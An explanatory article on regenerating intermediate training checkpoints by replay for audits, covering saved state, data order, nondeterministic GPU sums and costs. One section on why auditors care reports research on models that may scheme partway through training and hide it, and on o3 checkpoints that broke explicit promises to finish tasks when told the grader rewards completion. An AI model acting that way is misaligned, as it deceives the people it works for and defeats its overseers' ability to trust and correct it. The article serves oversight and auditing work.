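# Replaying training runs to regenerate checkpoints for audit

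## What does it mean to regenerate a checkpoint instead of storing it?

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts over thousands or millions of small updates. Developers keep the final weights and usually some earlier copies. Someone who later wants to know how the model changed during training may need weights that nobody saved. One way to get them is to load the nearest earlier copy and rerun the training from there to the point of interest. This is called replay, and an intermediate state it produces is called a regenerated checkpoint.

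### Weights, steps and saved states

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch, which is a small group of examples from the training data, and measures how badly the model predicts them. That measure is the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves each weight a little the other way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version of the rule roughly like this:

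W(t) = W(t−1) − η · g(t)

Here W(t) stands for the weights after step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, and η for the learning rate, which scales the update.

Large language models rarely train with a rule this simple. The common choices, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and use both to compute the next update. These averages are called the optimizer state. If they differ between two copies of a model, the copies can start with equal weights and still have different weights after the next step. For example, a simplified rule might keep a single average, updated to nine tenths of its old value plus one tenth of the new gradient, and then subtract a tenth of that average from the weight. If the weight is 1.0 and the new gradient is 1 in both copies, the weight becomes 0.99 in a copy whose old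 average was 0 and 0.90 in a copy whose old average was 1.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step. A weights-only checkpoint is enough to test the model by asking it questions and reading the answers. A full-state checkpoint can also resume training as if the run had never stopped, because it holds the whole training state, meaning everything the next step depends on: the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place in the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning that a client has bought from an outside provider, saves these same parts and rejects a weights-only copy as a starting point. Xia, Xu and Wang warn that if any part is missing, training can take a different path while the weights still look plausible.

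### One stored state fixes the later ones

Write S(t) for the training state after step t, x(t) for the batch at that step, and F for everything the program does in one step. Then

S(t) = F(S(t−1), x(t)).

If F repeats exactly, S(400) and x(401) determine S(401), S(401) and x(402) determine S(402), and so on to the end of the run. One stored state and the later batches, in order, therefore determine every later state bit for bit. If F repeats only approximately, the argument is weaker, because any error at step 401 becomes part of the input to step 402.

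Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and the developer stores the full state at the start and after every 100 steps, keeping 11 of the 1,001 states. If an auditor asks for S(437), the state after step 437, an engineer loads the state from step 400 and replays 37 steps, using batches 401 to 437 in their original order. The number of steps to replay is the remainder when the requested step is divided by the checkpoint interval, which is the number of steps between two stored full states. With an interval of 100, it averages 49.5 and never exceeds 99. Whether replaying those steps costs less than storing more states depends on the run.

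Replay only runs forwards. If the auditor asks for step 490, the engineer has to start from the stored state at step 400 and run 90 steps, even though the one at step 500 is only ten steps away. Jia and colleagues analysed running gradient descent backwards instead and concluded that it takes at least as much work as training.

The equation has held in small runs. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit across models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) re-ran training on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and matched all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model as well as the optimizer state. Both tests were fairly easy. Xia and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights and left the base model frozen, while Abdullah X used a single GPU with fixed software versions and a recording plan in place before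 training began. Neither result shows that F repeats exactly when thousands of chips train a model together.

### Why an auditor would ask for step 437

Suppose the final model of the toy run can write working attacks on computer systems, though nobody intended it to. The stored checkpoint at step 500 can also do this, but the one at step 400 cannot. The auditor wants to know which data the model was training on when it gained the capability. Replaying the run from step 400 to step 499 and saving the weights at each step regenerates all the checkpoints in between. The auditor tests step 450, then 425 or 475 depending on the result, and finds the step at which the capability appeared after at most seven tests.

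Stored checkpoints alone can leave a wide gap. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 steps apart. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so they could only date the change to the midpoint of the gap. Their search also relied on the ability persisting once it appeared, which they confirmed for their tasks. If a behaviour comes and goes, halving the range can miss it altogether, and the auditor would have to test far more of the states in between.

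Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders should be allowed to examine how a model developed, not just how it turned out. It suspects, though it is very uncertain, that a tendency to scheme could spike partway through training and be hidden by the end. There is firmer evidence that intermediate checkpoints can differ a great deal in ways that matter. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy trained on documents stating that the grader, the automated scorer used in training, rewards finishing the task. The other trained on documents stating that it rewards honesty. The researchers then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise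 in order to finish a task. The rates were 87% and 9% respectively for a late checkpoint, and 40% and 24% for an earlier one.

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints, so the next step is to find where in training it grew. Apollo Research proposes a similar pilot study, which would find two checkpoints that are very close together but behave very differently, and have the developer share only the training data from between them. If the stored checkpoints are too far apart for that, replay could regenerate a closer pair.

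### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Talk of "reproducing" a training run can refer to any of these:

- recovering the exact historical weights, so that the regenerated checkpoint is bitwise identical to the state the run passed through, with every bit equal and no tolerance;
- recovering weights that behave alike, whatever the individual numbers are;
- proving that the declared training took place, with the data and settings the developer claims.

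Similar behaviour is much easier to get than exact weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, point out that anyone with enough computing power can follow the published recipe of an open-source model and arrive at a similar one, with slightly different weights. For many purposes that is good enough. For dating a capability it may not be. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten Pythia runs at each model size that differed in their random starting point, and the same ability arrived at different steps in different runs. In some of the smaller models it never arrived. A fresh run that ends up with similar abilities is therefore poor evidence about when the original run acquired them. (A replay from step 400 that differs only by rounding errors starts out far closer to the original than a run with a new seed does, and the Pythia comparison leaves open how far such a replay would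 drift.)

Reproducing the exact weights does not prove that the declared training took place. If the developer of the toy run trained on undeclared data before step 400 and kept honest records from then on, a replay from step 400 to step 437 would still match perfectly. Xia and colleagues point out more generally that a corrupted state can pass through any number of later steps, each computed correctly. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), on audits of reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction for records protected by a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes. An intact chain and an exact replay establish that nobody altered the record afterwards and that others can regenerate it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

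In the toy example, the auditor can recover the weights at step 400 by reading them from disk, without replaying any steps. But to check that the developer computed step 400 as declared, the auditor has to start from step 300 and run 100 steps. The *ReplayAudit* procedure treats a step that falls on a stored checkpoint this way.

Jia and colleagues aim to prove that training took place. In their scheme, the trainer hands over the order of the batches and a series of intermediate weights, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps. They designed it for ownership disputes and outsourced training. The check tolerates small differences between machines, so it can pass without recovering the historical weights exactly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapts the idea for governments that want to verify compliance with rules on AI development. Chips would occasionally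 log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training data, settings and checkpoints, and an inspector would check that retraining from the transcript produces the logged weights.

An inspector in that position assumes that the developer may be cheating. An auditor who wants to know when a capability appeared may be working with a cooperative developer. In that case, exact recovery is enough if the stored state and records are genuine.

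### The same machine and a different machine

Exact recovery requires F to be repeatable, which can mean two things. A computation is deterministic if it gives bitwise identical results each time on the same hardware and software. It is cross-hardware reproducible if it gives bitwise identical results on different kinds of chip. Donaghy and colleagues, who built the Open-1B training run so that others could replay its steps on many kinds of hardware, note that people often conflate the two.

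Rounding alone can make two deterministic machines produce different results. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose two machines keep three significant digits and must add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The first works from left to right. It gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. The second machine adds the two small numbers first, getting 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Each machine is deterministic because it returns the same answer every time, but the two answers always differ. Real chips can differ in the same way. An ordinary processor may add a long list from end to end, while a GPU splits it into thousands of parts and combines them in a different order.

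If a training run is only deterministic, an auditor replaying it needs the same kind of chip and the same software as the original run. An auditor with different hardware needs cross-hardware reproducibility, which a machine-learning framework's ordinary "deterministic mode" does not provide.

### From debugging to hindsight logging

Programmers struggled to reproduce a program's execution long before anyone trained a large language model. The usual way to find a bug is to run the program again and watch it more closely, which fails when the program takes a different path each time. Programs that run several processes in parallel routinely do this, because the outcome can depend on which process reaches a shared piece of memory first. *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) surveys methods that record the chance choices made in one execution,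 then force the same choices in a replay. Some of these methods already combined checkpoints with records that go back only to the latest checkpoint.

The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, made this everyday practice. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes its principle. If rr records every input and source of chance that crosses a boundary around the program or arises inside it, the replayed state will match the recorded one. rr runs only one thread of the program at a time to keep the record manageable. Programs with little parallelism slow down by less than a factor of two, but heavily parallel programs slow down much more. Neural network training is highly parallel, which helps explain why work on exact training replay mostly tries to make the training step itself repeatable instead of recording every chance variation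 in timing.

*Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) brought record and replay to machine learning. Developers log a few values during training, such as the loss, and later wish they had logged more. Logging everything slows training. In one image-classification run, saving detailed statistics four times per pass through the data added 180% to the training time, or 26% with a more efficient logger. Recomputing everything from the beginning is also slow. The paper's compromise, borrowed from database crash recovery, is to save checkpoints periodically, add the missing log statements afterwards, and re-run the relevant stretch. Each stretch starts from its own checkpoint, so several machines can work at once. In the toy case, ten machines could regenerate all 1,000 states in the time one machine takes to run 100 steps.

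Hindsight logging is designed for debugging, so its standard of proof is relaxed. The tool, flor, compares the metrics logged in the original run and the replay, typically loss and accuracy, and warns the developer if they differ. Garcia and colleagues consider these metrics a fairly distinctive fingerprint of a run. Matching metrics may be enough for debugging, but they do not prove that the weights are bitwise identical.

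Flor's checkpoints can also be incomplete, because Flor automatically selects what to save and can miss something that changes during training, such as the component that sets the learning rate. Training cannot simply resume from such a checkpoint, even if its weights and optimizer state are correct. Flor instead starts the training script from the top, loads saved results in place of the long computations, and runs the remaining lines to rebuild whatever the checkpoint lacks.

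## What has to be recorded so that a stretch of training can be run again?

To compute S(401), a program needs the stored state S(400), the batch x(401) and the step function F. A record for replay has to cover all three, and F includes much more than the training code. Keeping code and data under version control covers only part of this. Huawei practitioners interviewed for *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) already did so with dedicated tools and still could not reproduce their models.

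| What the record needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The replay has nothing to start from |
| Optimizer state | The first update has the wrong size, and later updates start from the wrong weights |
| Random-number state | Dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, switches off different parts |
| Learning-rate position | Updates are too large or too small |
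| Data cursor (the place in the data) | The replay repeats or misses examples |
| Batch composition and order | The right examples arrive in the wrong groups or at the wrong steps |
| Gradient-accumulation boundaries | The program updates the weights at the wrong moments |
| Code version | F itself changes, for example after a bug fix |
| Library and driver versions | The same code can call routines that round differently |
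| Numeric settings | The chip keeps more or fewer digits, or uses a different algorithm |
| Layout of model and data across machines | Gradients add up in a different order, and the batches themselves may change |

Gradient accumulation lets a program train on batches that do not fit in memory. The program splits each batch into microbatches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. The number of microbatches per update can change during a run. In Open-1B, each GPU processed 4 microbatches per update at first, 6 after 4 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), and 12 after 360 billion. A replay that used 6 throughout would be wrong for the first 1% and the last 10% of the 400 billion tokens. Its learning rate would be wrong too, because Donaghy and colleagues tied the learning rate to the number of tokens consumed, not the number of updates.

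Some runs have to record more than the table lists. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health image classifier trained in time-limited sessions, so its developers had to save and resume often. Their saved state included a running average of the weights and a loss scaler. Very small gradients round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so the scaler multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by it. If the enlarged gradients overflow, the scaler skips the update and lowers the factor. This run skipped ten updates, and a replay that started with a different factor could skip different ones.

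### Why a weights-only checkpoint cannot start a replay

Adam moves each weight by roughly

η · m / √v

where m and v are the two running averages in the optimizer state, of past gradients and of their squares. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.

Suppose the gradient for one weight has long alternated between +1 and −1. With the usual setting, each new gradient makes up a tenth of m. The positive and negative gradients nearly cancel, so m is about 0.05 just after a +1, while v is 1, and the weight moves by 0.05η. If a replay loads the same weights without the averages m and v and takes the same step, the weight moves 19 times as far. After bias correction, m and v reflect only the newest gradient, so m/√v is 1 and the weight moves by η. On this first step, nearly every weight moves by about η, however small its gradient is.

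The averages rebuild quickly. After 50 steps, the old value of m would have a weight of only about 0.5% in the current one. But by then the weights differ from those in the original run and produce different gradients, so there is no reason to expect the replay to return to the original path.

A weights-only checkpoint can also lose precision. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024), which describes ByteDance's checkpointing system, counts a 32-bit copy of the weights as part of the optimizer state. The model computes with 16-bit weights, but the updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. A hundred updates of 0.0001 bring the 32-bit copy from 1 to 1.01, which rounds to 1.0078 in BF16. A checkpoint with only the 16-bit weights loses the difference. Which values make up the full state depends on the program. Open-1B's program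 rounds the weights to 16 bits after every update and keeps only the two averages in 32 bits, so saving its weights in 16 bits loses no precision.

### A 32-byte record for each microbatch

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) shows how compact the record of each step's inputs can be. Its system is meant to delete training examples by replaying training with those examples blanked out. With nothing blanked out, the same record gives an ordinary replay.

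Before training starts, the program writes a plan that lists the examples and settings for every microbatch. During training it logs 32 bytes per microbatch:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the example identifiers | 8 | Checks that the replay has the right examples in the right order |
| Random seed | 8 | Resets the random-number generators |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the exact value to apply |
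| Update number | 4 | Shows which weight update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Provides a check on the microbatch's size |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals accidental damage to the record |

The 8-byte tag can confirm a list of examples but cannot recover it, so a separate file, the manifest, stores the full identifiers in order. The replay program checks the manifest against the tag before it starts. The manifest is larger than the file of 32-byte records. In the largest test, it took 3.45 MB and the records took 0.65 MB.

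This log replaces some of the saved state with explicit values. The program resets every random-number generator before each microbatch, so a replay does not depend on how many random numbers the earlier microbatches used. The program also reads the learning rate from the log instead of computing it from a schedule.

Abdullah X got exact matches in all three tests, the largest of which used Pythia 2.8B. Of the other two, one continued the training of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and one fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The largest run had 20,256 microbatches, 16 for each of its 1,266 updates. Replaying it from the beginning took 3,192 seconds, about as long as the original run's 3,183.

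The record has to include how the examples were grouped as well as which examples were used. In one deletion experiment, Abdullah X removed 20 of the 20,256 examples from the smallest model's training data in two ways. One version left blank slots in their place, and the other closed the gaps and regrouped the rest. Both versions trained on the same remaining examples, but the difference in grouping led to different final weights. The distance between the two sets of weights, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 3.24, though this does not show which model is better.

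The main limit is that the developer has to make this record during the original run, because nobody can reset the random-number generators of a finished run. An ordinary run may still be replayable if its developer saved full-state checkpoints and can recompute the order of the data, but a missing seed or batch list can't be recovered from the final weights. Abdullah X also did not test training across several GPUs, where replay also depends on the layout.

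Chen and colleagues logged the results of the system calls that introduce randomness, as record-and-replay debuggers do, instead of setting seeds in advance. This suits developers who want training to stay random, for example because varied runs expose more bugs. However, the logging tool has to be running during the original training.

### Why the batches change when the number of machines changes

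In data-parallel training, each GPU processes a different part of the batch, often drawn from its own section of the dataset. Suppose the dataset has eight examples, numbered 0 to 7, and each batch has four. With two GPUs, the first gets examples 0 to 3 and the second gets 4 to 7. Each contributes two examples to the first batch, which contains 0, 1, 4 and 5. With four GPUs, each has a section of two examples and contributes one, so the first batch contains 0, 2, 4 and 6. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes the batches, even if the data and batch size stay the same.

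Other features of real data loaders can change the order of examples. Donaghy and colleagues list separate random-number generators on each GPU and separate queues of preloaded examples.

Packing makes it even harder to resume in the right place. To avoid wasting space, the loader combines short documents into one training sequence and splits long ones. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zephon* that the next batch then depends on the documents that came before it. The loader may be holding half-filled sequences, a buffer of shuffled examples, and counters that keep the mix of sources in proportion, and restarting from a given document number does not restore any of these.

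Böther and colleagues trained a language model with a billion weights and resumed training on different numbers of GPUs. The loss curves differed with a standard loader but overlapped with Zephon, their own loader, and hashes confirmed that Zephon gave every setup the same batches. Overlapping curves are weaker evidence than identical weights would be. Zephon splits the data into a fixed number of streams that does not depend on the number of GPUs, and saves the unfinished work in each stream. Older tools solved parts of this problem. Mosaic Streaming keeps the batches the same across different numbers of GPUs if the loader can find each example by a simple index. Grain can resume a packed stream exactly, but only if the setup stays the same.

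*Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang) describes a training system built for exact repetition. The system records the code version, the configuration and the installed Python packages, and saves the optimizer and random-number state. At its release, however, resuming a run on a different number of host machines still broke reproducibility.

In some runs, the program creates batches during training, for example by selecting examples according to the current state of the model. *BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training system should then save the finished batches, in order, as a permanent history. Many loaders discard each batch as soon as the GPUs have received it.

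### How Open-1B fixes the order of the data

Open-1B's loader puts all the training data in one global order before dividing it among the GPUs:

1. A random-number generator that starts from the run's seed picks which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document.
2. For each source, another generator shuffles the data files, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on the run's seed, the name of the source, the number of passes through the data and, for documents, the file.
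3. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens.
4. A fixed schedule assigns a range of windows to each weight update.
5. The GPUs share out the windows in that range. With R GPUs, numbered from 0, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R.

Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a run with 48 GPUs and to GPU 6 in a run with 24, but it belongs to the same update in both. If the number of microbatches per update doesn't divide evenly among the GPUs, some GPUs will sit idle.

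Even the choice of hash function can break a scheme like this. In step 2, the loader turns each source's name into a number with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Python's built-in hash function would make the replay unreliable because, by default, it gives different numbers for the same name each time the program starts.

To resume, the loader needs only the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator in step 1, and the tokens left over from an unfinished window. This small position record doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so an auditor with one GPU can use the same record as the original cluster.

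Open-1B uses a counter-based generator for random numbers outside the data loader. An ordinary generator keeps an internal state that changes with every draw, so each number depends on the draws before it. On a GPU, thousands of parallel lanes draw numbers at once, and which lane gets which number depends on how the program divides the work. A counter-based generator computes number i directly from the seed and i, so any lane on any machine can compute it without the earlier numbers. Open-1B needed this for its initial weights. The run used no dropout, so the only random choices after that were about the order of the data.

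The record has to include the original cluster's layout as well as the batches, even if the auditor uses only one GPU, because the order in which the gradients are added depends on that layout. Open-1B's original cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Its audit program can replay a step on one device by working through the share of each of the 48 GPUs in turn. The program adds the gradients within each machine first, then combines the machines' totals in the pairing the cluster used.

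### Restarts, skipped batches and changes made by hand

Large runs often depart from the plan in their configuration file. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months, across about 778,000 training jobs. One job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 runs in ten days. Some restarts followed hardware failures. At others, engineers installed faster code, changed the layout, skipped problematic batches or adjusted hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 GPUs, analyses 22 training sessions separated by recoveries.

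A restart doesn't affect replay if the program reloads the full state and continues with the same code, data and layout. The record must include any change and the step at which it took effect. In the toy run of 1,000 steps, if an engineer halved the learning rate at step 420, a replay from step 400 with the original configuration would match the original run for the first 19 steps and then diverge.

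Restarts can also leave the record with two versions of the same step. Open-1B ran in seven segments, and each restart went back to the latest stored checkpoint, so the cluster computed some steps twice. The developers compared hashes of the repeated steps to check that the restart had worked. If the two versions match, the auditor can use either. If the engineers changed something before restarting, the record has to show which version led to the final model.

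A training run can skip updates because of a rule in the code or because an engineer decides to. Open-1B's program skipped five updates whenever the overall size of the gradient exceeded 5, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. An exact replay with the same code will skip the same updates. An approximate replay might not, because a gradient of 5.001 in the original could come out as 4.999, and the replay would then apply five updates that the original skipped. If the log records each skip, the replay can follow the log instead of the rule. When an engineer removes a batch by hand, the log may be the only record of that decision. The log also needs to show what happened to the rest of the state. In *CropCop*, for example, skipping an update left the state that depends on the optimizer unchanged.

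Changes made without a restart can be easy to miss. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for running reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. In one run, the system made six changes without stopping. Four repaired the grader, and the other two introduced a penalty with a strength of 0.001 at step 22 and raised it to 0.01 at step 27. *AutoRL* lists the step at which each of the six took effect, which a replay needs. In another case, a single change lowered the learning rate and switched parts of the calculation to 32-bit arithmetic.

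### How large is the log?

In Abdullah X's largest test, the 32-byte records and the manifest totaled 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of one 11.1 GB checkpoint. That run was very short for the model's size. A large pre-training run has far more microbatches per weight, so its log is larger relative to a checkpoint.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan et al.) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *FastPersist* (2024), a typical checkpoint uses 2 bytes per weight for the model and 12 for Adam's state. At that rate, a full-state checkpoint of a model this size takes about 9.4 TB.

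If each microbatch holds one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the run has about 3.6 billion microbatches. Abdullah X's log used about 202 bytes per microbatch, including the manifest. At that rate, the log for this run would take up 0.73 TB, or 8% of the size of one checkpoint. A manifest with a single 8-byte identifier per sequence would reduce the total to about 145 GB, or 1.5%. These are rough estimates, and packing several documents into each sequence would add more identifiers. With a scheme like Open-1B's, the seed determines the order, so the developer does not need to store the list of identifiers.

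The log only points to the training data, so the developer also has to keep the data itself. At 4 bytes per token, 14.8 trillion tokens take up about 59 TB, the size of six checkpoints. Saving every finished batch would take about another 59 TB for text, but could take far more for video. In one robot-training example from Sun and colleagues, preparing a recording for training expanded it from 365 MiB to 22.2 GiB, and more strongly compressed versions expanded by a factor of up to 9,068.

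## Why can the same run give different weights on the same machines, and what stops it?

A replay can start from the right state, use the right batches and seeds, and still end with different weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the last stage of a language model's training with the same starting weights, seed and division of work among GPUs. In short test runs, the losses matched for two steps and differed from the third on. The seed fixed the order of the data, but no setting fixed the order in which the GPUs added up their results.

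### How rounding makes the order of a sum matter

With three significant digits, as in the earlier example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The number formats computers use keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic, where adding 0.000001 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.000001.

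The order in which a program adds up a long sum is its reduction order. A single processor working through a list uses the same order every time. A large GPU has more than a hundred processors, which run groups of threads called thread blocks. Suppose three thread blocks add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 to a shared total that starts at zero and is rounded to three significant digits after each addition. If the block with the 100 finishes first, the total ends at 100. If it finishes last, the total ends at 101. Which block finishes first can depend on tiny timing differences that no training log records.

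The variation comes from a few parts of a training step, and much of the step is free of it. Qiang and colleagues point out that operations on one number at a time, such as activation functions, involve no sum. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually add numbers within one thread block, in a fixed order.

### Where the order varies

Attention is the part of a language model in which each token draws information from other tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token and compares the queries with the keys. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the gradient for each query is a sum of contributions from every key it was compared with. FlashAttention, a popular family of attention kernels (programs that run on a GPU), assigns each block of keys to a different processor. The gradients for those keys and values can stay on that processor, but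 the gradient for a query needs contributions from many processors. Each processor adds its contribution to a shared total with an atomic addition, which prevents simultaneous contributions from overwriting each other but does not fix the order in which they are added.

Qiang and colleagues ran identical backward passes ten times. For attention in which tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, as in most language models, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00049. With deterministic kernels it was exactly zero. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) tested several ordinary attention kernels on inputs of different shapes, and each kernel reproduced its own results bit for bit on at most 8% of the shapes.

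Matrix multiplication can vary too. Each number in the result is a sum of many products, and a kernel normally computes each sum in one thread block. When the result has too few numbers to keep the GPU busy, the kernel may use split-K, which divides each sum among several blocks and combines the parts at the end. If the parts are combined in the order they arrive, the result varies. Qiang and colleagues say that turning split-K off usually slows large-batch training only slightly, because there are already enough separate sums to occupy the GPU.

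Even if every kernel is deterministic, a repeated run can give different weights if the software picks a different kernel. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that settings such as the number of threads and how many numbers each thread holds can change the reduction order. Two versions that do the same mathematics can therefore give results that differ in the last digits. If they are almost equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing can change which one the autotuner picks. Some settings don't affect the result. Loading data further in advance, for example, changes when the numbers arrive but not the order in which the kernel adds them.

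The remedy is to switch autotuning off or reuse the original choice of kernel, though the fixed kernel may not be the fastest. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares compiled kernels and groups those that are certain to give bit-for-bit identical results, so an autotuner can look for the fastest kernel within one group.

Scratch memory, or workspace, can also affect the choice of algorithm. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, may choose its workspace differently when a program runs several queues of work at once. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a debugging system from ByteDance and the University of Michigan, sets a fixed workspace to keep the reduction order stable.

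The same problem arises between GPUs. In data-parallel training, a communication library adds up the gradients from all the GPUs. With four GPUs, a ring passes a running total from one to the next and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. A tree adds in pairs and computes (a + b) + (c + d). The library can switch between these methods depending on the network layout, and can also divide the gradients into chunks differently. At ByteDance, the loss once drifted on one type of machine because the library had built a different tree there, and engineers took three days to find the cause. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by keeping the algorithm, the protocol, the network layout and the way the software groups gradients for sending the same. This gives up any speed the library would have gained by adapting to the network.

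Some models can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.7301 and 0.7300, an error of 0.0002 in one score can reverse their order. The token then goes to a different expert, whose weights receive the gradient. Routing is deterministic only if every earlier operation is too, because the router uses the results of those operations.

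None of these orders depends on the seed, so the developer has to use deterministic kernels during the original run. If the developer switches them on only for the replay, the replay is repeatable but may use an order that the original run never used.

### Four ways to fix a sum

One fix keeps the shared total but makes the thread blocks add to it in a fixed order. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) explains that FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode does this for the query gradients. Each block must wait its turn, even if its contribution is ready.

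Better scheduling can remove much of the waiting. Suppose four processors each contribute to four parts of the gradient. If all four start with part 0, three have to wait. In a schedule from Qiang and colleagues, processor 0 handles the parts in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, processor 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on. No two processors need the same part at once, and each part still receives its contributions in a fixed order. This schedule suits attention in which every token attends to every other token. For language models, where later tokens attend to more tokens, Qiang and colleagues use variants that also even out the work. Their schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, although the simple rotation was slightly slower than that mode on the longest sequences they tested.

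Another fix is to store each contribution separately in memory and have a second kernel add them up in a fixed order. FlashAttention-2 takes this approach, which needs more memory and an extra pass. A kernel can also assign each part of the result to one thread block, so no other block adds to it. In attention, this can mean reading the keys and values twice.

Achanta's solution produces the same sum in any order. The kernel first chooses a grid of evenly spaced values and rounds every contribution to the nearest one. It then adds whole numbers of grid steps, which is exact unless the total overflows the memory set aside for it. In the earlier example, with a grid of tenths, the contributions become 1,000, 4 and 4 steps, which add up to 1,008 in any order. Choosing the grid is difficult because it must be fine enough to keep the result accurate but coarse enough to prevent overflow. Achanta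 derives a limit on the size of the query gradient from the largest values in the inputs, which the kernel can find beforehand with little computation.

Three runs of 2,000 steps with this kernel gave bitwise identical weights. Their validation loss was 3.946, within the range of 3.939 to 3.951 for other kernels, so the extra rounding did not visibly worsen the loss. But Achanta tested the kernel on a single H100, and it works only on that generation of NVIDIA chips.

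### What deterministic training costs

Most published measurements cover individual operations:

| Deterministic operation | Cost compared with the ordinary version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 backward pass, worst case | 37.9% less throughput, or 61% more time | Qiang and colleagues |
| FlashAttention-3 backward pass | 24% more time | Achanta |
| FlashAttention-4 backward pass | 19% more time | Achanta |
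| Sums inside a kernel, in a fixed balanced order | Within 10% for 19 of 27 kernels | Yang and colleagues |
| Whole training step of a model with a billion weights, with integer sums in attention | Within 0.5% of the ordinary kernels | Achanta |

A whole run slows down by less than the attention figures suggest, because the backward pass of attention is only part of each step. If that pass takes 15% of the time and becomes 24% slower, the step takes 3.6% longer. Qiang and colleagues timed complete transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, and found that their schedules saved about 5% on average compared with FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. They report similar savings in training on thousands of GPUs.

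A fixed order need not be slow. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven rounds. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, takes three rounds if enough threads are available, and that order is just as easy to fix. On the H100, five of the ten kernels that Yang and colleagues tested ran faster with the fixed order than without it, because the data was better arranged.

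Open-1B's training slowed down far more, because its steps had to be reproducible on different kinds of chip. On one machine, Donaghy and colleagues found its training program 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, the framework most researchers use. On six machines the gap narrowed to about 5 times, partly because the cluster's slow network reduced PyTorch's speed by a larger proportion.

### Why one switch is rarely enough

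PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces operations known to vary and raises an error if it has no replacement, but it can miss some sources of variation. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), which concerns text generation rather than training, a repeated computation matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, and deterministic mode did not fix this. The cause was an attention kernel in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library, and disabling it made every position match without slowing generation.

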